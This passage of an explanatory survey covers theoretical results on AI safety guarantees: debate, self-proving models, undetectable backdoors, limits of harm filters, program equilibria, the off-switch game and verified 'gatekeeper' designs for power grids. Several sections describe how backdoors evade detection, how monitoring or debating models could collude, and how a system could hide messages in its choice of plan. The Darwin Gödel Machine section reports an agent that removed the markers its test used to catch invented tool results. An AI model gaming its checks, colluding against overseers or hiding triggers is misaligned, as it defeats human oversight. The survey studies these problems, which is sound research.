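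These guarantees are averages over questions, so a false argument can still win occasionally. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Alice's guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks as the debate gets deeper, to 1/4,096 for five rounds and a ρ of 4. The proof shows that Bob exists, but it constructs him by a procedure that needs the true answers, so it doesn't provide a practical way to train him. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of its definition of stability. Three of the authors found the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

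The debate theorems all describe the best strategies in a game. They do not show that training produces debaters who use these strategies, or who stay honest once nobody is judging them. The theorems also rely on a human's final judgement. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers the more realistic case of a reviewer who can make mistakes.

### Models that prove their answers

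A program can replace the human judge for some questions. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to answer a question and then prove to a hand-written verifier that the answer is right.

Their test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 48 and 18, it is 6. A verifier can confirm that 6 divides both numbers, but it also needs to know that no larger number does. A prover can show this by supplying the equation

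6 = 3 × 18 − 1 × 48.

Any number that divides both 18 and 48 also divides the right-hand side, so it must divide 6. The verifier only has to do some multiplication and division, no matter how the prover found the equation.

A verifier with soundness error s accepts any wrong answer to any question with probability at most s, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the verifier works. The guarantee therefore covers each answer the user receives, whereas a test score describes only an average. If the model convinces the verifier on a fraction β of all questions, it answers at least a fraction β − s of all questions correctly. When the model gives a wrong answer, the verifier usually rejects it.

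Amit and colleagues describe two training methods. One trains the model to imitate exchanges that the verifier accepted. The other has the model interact with the verifier and reinforces successful exchanges, which works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. Their proof that the first method converges assumes a concavity condition that neural networks do not generally satisfy. This limitation matters less than it would for other guarantees, because the verifier's soundness does not depend on how training went.

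The second method is closely related to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Zhu and colleagues used for their generalisation bounds. Developers who train models this way often check responses against an answer key that will not exist in real use. The guarantee for each answer applies only if a sound verifier also checks that answer after training.

So far, Amit and colleagues have trained such a model only for simple arithmetic. Their theory covers any question with an interactive proof, including every problem in PSPACE, but someone must first formally define what counts as a correct answer. Neural network verifiers face the same obstacle in checking for harmful plans, because someone would first have to formally define "harmful".

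### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find

In an interactive proof, a system tries to prove a claim to a checker. A user may instead want to check a finished model for behaviour that its maker has hidden, such as a backdoor, which changes the model's output when the input contains a secret trigger.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a tiny change to their forms that guarantees approval. Whether the bank could discover this depends on what it can see:

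- **The bank can only run the model.** If secure digital signatures exist, any model can contain a backdoor that the bank cannot feasibly find. Without the key, no efficient method finds even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.
- **The bank also has the weights and the training data.** For two simple training methods, no efficient procedure can distinguish a model with a backdoor from an honest one. This assumes that certain problems about lattices or hidden structure in random data are hard.

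The second result also limits the verifiers described earlier. Suppose a training method always produces networks that are robust to small changes in the input, but someone can plant an undetectable backdoor that makes every input vulnerable to a small change. An efficient, sound verifier that certified the honest networks would have to reject the backdoored ones, which would expose the backdoor, so no such verifier can exist. A slower one might, because the theorems rule out only efficient detection.

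The bank could also supply the random numbers for training and require a proof that the company followed the agreed procedure, though producing such a proof takes much more computation than training alone. Another option is to add random noise to each input before running the model, but this helps only if the bank knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. Training the model further is less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors survive it.

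### Filters weaker than the model

Many developers use a separate filter to block dangerous requests before they reach a model, or to block dangerous answers before they reach the user. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that both kinds of filter can fail.

Their main theorem concerns a request filter that runs much faster than the model. It assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long computation to solve. Under this assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there are a model and a harmful source whose requests the filter cannot distinguish from the innocent ones. Only the model runs long enough to work out what the request means. Two further theorems cover slower filters, up to any polynomial running time, but assume that the model is built to cooperate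 with malicious users. Filters that are allowed to rewrite requests can also fail if text watermarks exist that survive the same kinds of edit.

Ball and colleagues prove a limit on filters that check a model's answers. For any model, there is a second model whose answers are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But the standard of harm is constructed for the proof, and neither the filter nor the model can consult it, so the theorem does not show that the harms people care about are this hard to recognise.

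The paper concludes that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. That is a broad conclusion to draw from theorems showing that certain models exist, and the authors call those models contrived. Like the undecidability results, the theorems leave open whether a filter can work for one particular model.

The main theorem also assumes that the filter works alone. In a debate, the weak judge has help from a second system that can be as powerful as the model. If the second system had as much time as the model, it could solve the puzzle and show the judge what the request meant.

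### When defence is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who only has to decide whether a particular input activates a backdoor. They describe a game:

1. An attacker chooses an ordinary function f from some class.
2. Chance picks a trigger input x*.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class that gives the wrong answer on x* but agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
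4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and no defence would work.

A defender with unlimited computation wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/D, where D is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender trains fresh functions on samples of the suspect function's answers and rejects the suspicious input if most of them disagree with the suspect function on it. A very rare exception is unlikely to appear in those samples, so the fresh functions tend to give the original answer.

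Practical defenders have limited time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that such defenders can still succeed for any efficiently learnable class of functions. The defenders cannot succeed for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions exist and a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour.

Sometimes the structure of a function makes defence easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, an answer that takes 40 tests to reach applies to only one input in 2⁴⁰. A defender can therefore count the tests and reject inputs that need too many, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

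A user can also remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that relies on the structure of the correct answers. Suppose the true function is linear, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). Instead of running the model on x, a user can pick a random r, run the model on x + r and r, and subtract the second output from the first. Each of these inputs is random on its own, so it is very unlikely to contain the trigger. No comparable rule is known for judging whether a paragraph of text is harmful.

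*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The attacker labels some inputs as triggers and others as normal, and training has to learn the rule that separates them. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule about as accurately as the model learned it. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

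Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the easy case, the trigger was a large number at one secret position in a list of 16. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. In the hard case, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

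The theorem assumes that the defender can see the weights, knows the training procedure, and already has representative examples of inputs that do and do not activate the backdoor. Finding those examples can be the hardest part. When Kaneko used an existing search method to find likely triggers, the defence worked for simple ones but mostly failed when a trigger required ten different phrases together.

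### Ordinary training

Someone designs the undetectable backdoors and the models that defeat filters to escape detection. The theorems do not show how likely ordinary training is to produce such a model by accident. Kaneko's hard case is some evidence that this is unlikely, since gradient descent could not learn the rule even when an attacker wanted it to.

However, Kaneko's theorem does not guarantee that a developer can find unwanted behaviour that arose by accident, because nobody has labelled examples of it until the model misbehaves. The model's rule for when to misbehave might also come from somewhere other than labels. A capable model could learn from ordinary text how to check a digital signature, or how to check whether two numbers multiply to RSA-2048, as in ARC's example. If it used such a check to decide when to misbehave, testers could not produce the trigger, and the theorem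 would not apply.

The voting defence has a different weakness. It detects behaviour that is unusual for functions of that class, so it could miss a badly generalised goal if training tends to produce it. In CoinRun, agents trained to imitate one that runs to the right would probably also run to the right. They would agree with it even on an unusual level of the game, so the defender would accept its behaviour.

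These differences suggest that accidental failures may be easier to find than deliberate backdoors, because no attacker has hidden them. However, the positive theorems do not directly apply to accidental failures, because each requires something that ordinary training does not provide, such as a clean function to compare with or labelled examples of the fault.

### The cost of agreement

A checker also needs to know what to check for. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Aran Nayebi (2025) studies how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree on this. N agents, some human and some artificial, must agree on M objectives closely enough that their estimates differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

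Nayebi proves a lower bound on the communication agents need to reach agreement, which grows with both the number of objectives and the number of agents. More computing power does not remove this requirement, because the agents start with different information and have to exchange it. The bound is for the worst case, so people and AI systems that already share most of their assumptions might need much less communication. He also gives procedures for reaching agreement, including for agents with limited computation and noisy communication.

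Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and recommends agreeing on a smaller set of objectives that matter most for safety. A smaller set would also be easier to turn into specifications that a verifier can check, but the verifier would not check the values left out.

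## What can be proved about agents that reason about each other or their successors?

In an interactive proof, the verifier learns about the prover only by asking questions. AI agents may also be able to read each other's code before they act. Each agent's choice can then depend on what it can prove about the other's choice, which appears circular.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other's follow the same rule.

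| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they would get 2 each if they both cooperated.

### Program games

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs an action. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one per player, in which no player could do better by submitting a different one.

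Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of this one, and otherwise defect". Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though they play the game only once.

Tennenholtz also proved a theorem for games in general, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates. A set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce it with independently chosen strategies and it gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Mutual defection also meets this condition, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not that it will happen.

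The equilibrium based on exact copies is fragile, because both programs defect if one player adds even a comment to their program. A more robust program would respond to what the other program does rather than how its code is written.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

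When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which seems to lead to an endless regress. In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let □P stand for "P has a proof" in some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. The theorem states that

if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, then P is true." Suppose the system proves □P → P.

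1. If Ψ has a proof, the system can also prove that Ψ has a proof, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. Combining the two gives a proof of P. So □Ψ implies □P.
2. By assumption, □P implies P. So □Ψ implies P.
3. That is exactly what Ψ states, so the system has now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, P follows from step 2.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second one does. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true. The system can prove this implication from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B". Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

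FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot looks for this second proof in a stronger system, which adds an axiom stating that the first system is consistent. It needs the axiom to prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector. FairBot does so because the first system contains no proof that the defector cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates, so ruling out such a proof requires consistency, which Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove about itself.

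### Proofs of limited length

These results assume an unlimited search for proofs, which no computer can perform. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for bounded agents. Let P(k) be a statement about a number k, and suppose the system proves that, for every k,

(P(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters) → P(k).

If f grows fast enough, there is some threshold above which the system proves P(k) for every k.

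How fast f(k) must grow depends on how much longer it takes to prove that a proof exists than to write the proof itself. Critch expects a constant factor for practical systems, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than any multiple of log k. The logarithm appears because the argument has to mention k, and the number of digits in k is proportional to log k. A limit of one billion characters takes ten digits to write, which leaves plenty of room for the rest of the proof. For a FairBot that searches proofs of up to k characters, f(k) is k, so two FairBots with large enough limits cooperate.

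The theorem proves that the threshold exists but does not give its value. Below the threshold, the programs may fail to cooperate because the proofs they need are longer than their limit allows. For example, a FairBot limited to proofs of ten characters defects even against a program that always cooperates.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) examines CUPOD, a counterpart to FairBot that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with large limits on proof length defect against each other, because the same theorem implies that each proves the other will defect. This happens even though CUPOD looks friendlier than FairBot, since it never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

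Critch and colleagues left open what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question for one proof system. In that system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into CUPOD, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. The proof language Lean checked this result and the others in the table, all of which apply when the limits are large enough.

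| | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector | Against FairBot | Against CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate | Only CUPOD cooperates |
| CUPOD | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only CUPOD cooperates | Both defect |

Some contests remain unresolved because it can be hard to prove that another program's search will fail. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof of up to k characters that it will defect, and cooperates if it finds one. Like the program described earlier that searches for a certificate of its own safety, it never finds one, so it defects. But an opponent with the same limit cannot prove that it will. Duclaux and colleagues link the unresolved contests to an open question about how long a proof a system needs to show that it has no proof of a contradiction of up to n characters.

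Finding a proof can also take far too long. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters to search. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so two FairBots could try a known proof of their own cooperation first and finish almost immediately. Trying a known proof first would not help against an opponent that is hard to analyse. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

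### Simulation instead of proof

A program can also predict its opponent by running it, but two programs that always simulate each other never stop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that avoids this. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it. If ε is 0.01, the simulations go about 100 levels deep on average, and the chance that they go beyond 500 is about 0.7%. The innermost program cooperates, and each program outside it copies the move it simulated, so both programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

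The program is slightly exploitable because it cooperates with a constant defector 1% of the time. The defector earns 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02 on average, well below the 2 it would get by cooperating. The method works even when the opponent's code is not interpretable, since the code only has to run. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), such programs also cooperate with FairBots that rely on proofs.

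With three players, each program must simulate two others. When ε is 0.01, each simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulation goes. This recovers almost all the equilibria in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation cannot achieve all of them without shared randomness.

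The simulated programs in this construction cannot detect that they are in a simulation. A language model that behaves differently when it detects a test would violate that condition. Running a model once also takes a lot of compute, and a hundred nested runs would take even more.

Agents can also learn to cooperate without reading any code. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that two of their boundedly rational inductive agents, which test hypotheses by the rewards they predict, can converge to any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes mutual cooperation, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach it.

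### Language models as players

Language models can predict what a program will do from its code, without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but any error rate above zero removes FairBot's guarantee, because an agent that acts on a mistaken prediction can cooperate with a defector.

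They then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other over ten rounds of revision. Some agents had instructions to avoid deception, some to use it, and some to maximise their payoff. Programs that analysed their opponent's code during play were most common in the first round. After that, the agents mostly studied earlier rounds and adjusted their next program. The researchers used the payoffs to simulate which types would spread in a population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could be stable. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the payoff maximisers took over the population.

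Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaced code with short descriptions of strategies in ordinary language. One player decides whether to share a sum equally or take all of it, and a language model works out what that player's strategy implies for the given recipient. Among nine strategies, the one that shares if and only if the recipient would share with it scored highest. The one that always takes scored lowest, since only the strategy that always shares gave it anything.

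When the winning strategy meets itself, its rule is consistent with both sharing and taking. For FairBot, Löb's theorem proves that it cooperates with itself. Here the language model shared, but no theorem guarantees that another model would do the same. Earlier contests show that arbitrary code is hard to analyse. Glass recounts that in a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other's source, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

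### Partial information and collusion

Real agents usually know less about each other than players in a program game do. Duclaux and colleagues therefore let each program receive only partial information about its opponent. They prove that if both players can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other, the program game's pure equilibria give the same outcomes as the original game's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, an agent that sees only how another behaves in tests cannot reward or punish what the other does outside them.

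In experiments with a small collection of programs, more information generally led to more cooperation. When the programs had full information, every simulated population that started from a random mix of eight programs ended in mutual cooperation.

Cooperation between AI agents can be undesirable when one model monitors another or two models debate in front of a judge, because the models might cooperate against the people who rely on them. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that developers may need to control how much such agents can learn about one another. The theorems show that agents can collude without communicating during the task, because each may be able to work out in advance what the other will do.

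### The off-switch game

An agent may also have to reason about a person who can switch it off. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this situation as the off-switch game. A robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, it does not know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person knows U and always chooses correctly, deferring is worth

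E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the better of acting and switching off, so a robot that wants what the person wants never loses by deferring.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 6, because the person blocks every bad action. Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at rate e. Deferring is then worth

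0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This exceeds 2 only while e is below 0.4. Above that rate, the robot does better by ignoring the person.

The more confident the robot is, the fewer errors by the person it can tolerate. If it gives the action a 95% chance of being good, deferring is better only while the person errs less than 5% of the time. The robot's confidence may also be mistaken. Suppose it is 99% sure the action is good, but the true probability is still 60% and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot will act at once and earn 2 on average, whereas deferring would have earned 5.5.

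The guarantee therefore requires a competent person and a robot that has accurate beliefs and aims to do what the person wants. Ordinary training establishes none of these conditions. A robot with a different goal might have no reason to defer even to a person whose judgment is perfect.

### Trusting a successor

An AI system that helps to design its own replacement faces a further problem, because the replacement may be more capable than it is. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in a system S that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot predict each of the successor's actions, so it needs a general argument that whatever the successor proves safe will be safe:

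□(action b is safe) → action b is safe, for every b.

By Löb's theorem, S can prove this for a particular action only if it can prove that the action is safe. So if there is any action that S cannot prove safe, S cannot prove the general statement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

The obstacle arises when the case for a successor's safety depends on trusting the successor's own reasoning. An agent may still be able to prove properties of particular successors. For example, it could build a controller with a barrier function and prove that the controller avoids collisions. S may still be sound, and people may have excellent reasons to trust it, but the agent cannot turn that trust into a proof within S.

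One partial solution is a sequence of systems, each with an axiom that everything provable in the system below it is true. An agent using system 100 can approve a successor using system 99, which can approve one using system 98. But each generation uses a weaker system than the last, and the sequence ends after 100 steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described constructions in which every generation uses the same system but trusts its successor's conclusions only in a slightly weakened form.

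Later work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discussed the danger of an agent trusting its successors too much. Suppose an agent must ensure that somebody eventually presses a button, and each generation can press it or leave it to the next. If every generation could prove that its successor's reasoning is correct, each could conclude that its successor will get the button pressed and so do nothing, in which case nobody would ever press it. This failure depends on the goal being a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happen but sets no deadline. With a deadline, the last generation would have nobody to leave the task to.

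Limiting the length of proofs reduces the obstacle to the amount of computation required. For any fixed n, S can in principle prove that everything it proves in at most n characters is true, because there are finitely many such proofs to check. But checking them all would mean doing all of the successor's possible reasoning in advance. Duclaux and colleagues' open question about consistency proofs concerns how much shorter than this exhaustive check an argument can be, even for the simpler claim that the successor will never prove a contradiction.

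### Gödel machines

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after its proof searcher has shown that the change increases expected utility (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). If its axioms about its hardware, environment and utility are correct, each change is an improvement in expectation.

That guarantee is hard to use. The axioms would have to describe the environment well enough to calculate expected utility, and the machine would have to reject every useful change that it could not prove useful. For example, nobody has a proof that a new editing tool or different instructions will improve the code a language model writes.

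*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. Each of its coding agents consists of a fixed language model and the code that surrounds it. In each round, the system selects agents from an archive, has them modify their own code, and tests the results on programming tasks. It adds working versions to the archive, even those that are not the best so far, because a mediocre agent may have a better descendant. Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

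Such results show that self-modification can work without proofs, but they give no guarantee about the next modification. Repeatedly selecting agents on the same tasks can also make the scores too optimistic. An agent can also learn to satisfy the test instead of solving the problem. In one experiment, researchers tried to stop agents from inventing the results of software tools they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect invented results.

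Later systems search differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. But *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that produces modifications, so an analysis of that procedure may no longer apply after the next change.

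## Can advanced AI be proved safe relative to a model of the world?

A Gödel machine needs axioms that describe its environment, and a barrier function needs a model of how the car or robot moves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such descriptions as the basis for safety guarantees for advanced AI in general. In this approach, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification in that model.

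Formally, a world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

For each state in S and action in A, the world model gives a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. As in infra-Bayesianism, a set can represent uncertainty that a single probability distribution cannot. The specification ψ assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each policy π and world model m. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. For example, ψ could be the highest probability of a blackout in the next day under any distribution the model allows, and the permitted range could be 0 to 0.001.

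The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. The specification should reflect the level of risk that society accepts.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the proof covers all possible worlds |
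| Specification (levels 0–7) | 1: human judges rely on their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches at least level 8, where it can calculate how much remains unchecked when it stops.

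The proposal does not require anyone to understand how the AI system works. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model may be easier to interpret than a policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes how such a system might operate. He wrote this thesis for a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. A "gatekeeper" would stand between a powerful AI system and the world:

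1. AI models help experts write the world model and specification in a formal language, and teams of people audit both.
2. An AI system produces a plan, or trains a smaller network to act as a controller.
3. An AI system searches for a proof that the plan or controller meets the specification.
4. A simple program, which is itself verified, checks the proof. The plan or controller goes into use only if the proof is valid.
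5. A monitor compares new observations with the world model, and a backup controller takes over if they disagree.

Nobody has to trust the AI system that finds the proof, because the checker would reject an invalid one. But a system with harmful aims could choose among several valid plans, perhaps to hide a message in its choice. Nora Ammann, another author of the proposal, suggests that the gatekeeper could also demand a proof that the plan is the only one that meets the specification (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). The AI system could then communicate at most one bit, by giving the plan or declining to.

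### Balancing a power grid

Dalrymple's thesis lists electricity grids among the possible early applications. It recommends problems that scientists already understand in principle, where mistakes have serious consequences and there are existing controllers to compare with. Grid operators' practices are also suitable, since operators already plan for adverse conditions and build monitoring and fallback into the grid's design (*Assured autonomy*, 2025).

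A grid's supply has to match demand at every moment, or its frequency drifts and equipment may start to disconnect. Suppose an AI controller sets the output of each power plant and battery. The specification might require that frequency and voltage stay within set limits and that no line overheats. To prove this, the world model would have to include at least:

- how quickly each plant and battery can change its output, and how often it fails;
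- how the lines are connected, how much current each can carry, and how the whole network responds when one fails;
- the weather and the demand for electricity, including the effect of new rooftop solar panels;
- the automatic switches that disconnect faulty equipment;
- the sensors, communication links and computers, and what an attacker could do to them;
- the operators who may override the controller, and the customers who respond to prices.

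Events elsewhere matter too. Dalrymple gives the example of an epidemic in which a lockdown changes the pattern of demand.

Researchers have built parts of such a system in simulation. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026), a network trained on simulated operating records proposes actions, and a physics-based program checks them. The checks rejected about 1% of proposals, and a conventional controller took over when an action would have changed the frequency too quickly. The checks cover dips in frequency and overheating, but not voltage collapse or oscillations between distant parts of the grid, so an action could pass every check and still contribute to a voltage collapse.

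*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) similarly combines a learned policy with a shield and calls tests with more realistic simulators or human operators a critical step towards deployment. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) lists real-time control and the coordination of protective equipment as open problems for agents based on language models.

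### Objections to the world model

Engineers have good equations for generators and power lines, but nobody has complete rules for a human body, let alone a society. Even perfect rules would be useless without data on the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Critics conclude that proofs will cover only rough approximations of the situations that matter most.

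In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues that advocates of formal verification have promised too much. He says the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would prefer to analyse specific threats directly. His main example is a separate proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the original one. They want DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans, but biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

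He also objects that the weights of even a small language model are far too complex to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the gatekeeper would verify a large model's plans, or a much smaller controller, rather than the large model itself.

The objection about the world model is harder to answer, because small errors add up. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

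(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, like the chance of a failure-free run in the earlier calculations. The value of ε depends on the real world, so no proof within the model can establish it. The proposal therefore still depends on testing, now of the model, with the usual limits of failure-free tests. An advantage of testing the model is that engineers can compare a grid model with years of records before any AI system controls the grid. But a new controller may push the grid into conditions that the records don't include.

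### Conservative models and narrow uses

Ammann's main reply is that a world model can be accurate without being exact. It only has to be a sound over-approximation, which means that the model allows everything that could really happen.

Suppose that, in a model of a power grid, demand in the next hour will be between 29 and 32 gigawatts, wind farms will supply between 4 and 7, and at most one other plant, of up to 1 gigawatt, will fail. In the worst case, the other plants must supply 32 − 4 = 28 gigawatts after losing one. This proves, without an exact forecast, that a plan with 29 gigawatts of other plants ready has enough capacity. But if a heatwave raises demand to 34 gigawatts, the model is false and the proof no longer applies. Widening the ranges makes this less likely but requires more plants on standby.

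Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way. The model would list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier would require safety in every case. This could work for customers who switch appliances on and off, but not for a chatbot, because users might do almost anything with an answer and so hardly any answer would pass. Ammann accepts that natural language is too open-ended for this method, and recommends the method for uses such as grids and supply chains.

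Ammann is more optimistic about biology. One critic argued that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would take a molecular simulation of an entire body. She replies that to show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. That means modelling each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she says it is still too hard to carry out. Passing it would not show that a piece of DNA is safe, because a gene for a toxin could harm people without helping any virus enter a cell.

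In a forum comment, Martinez Suñe adds that the proposal does not require a zero failure rate, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm. This makes proofs possible in a random world, but the verifier still calculates the probability from the model.

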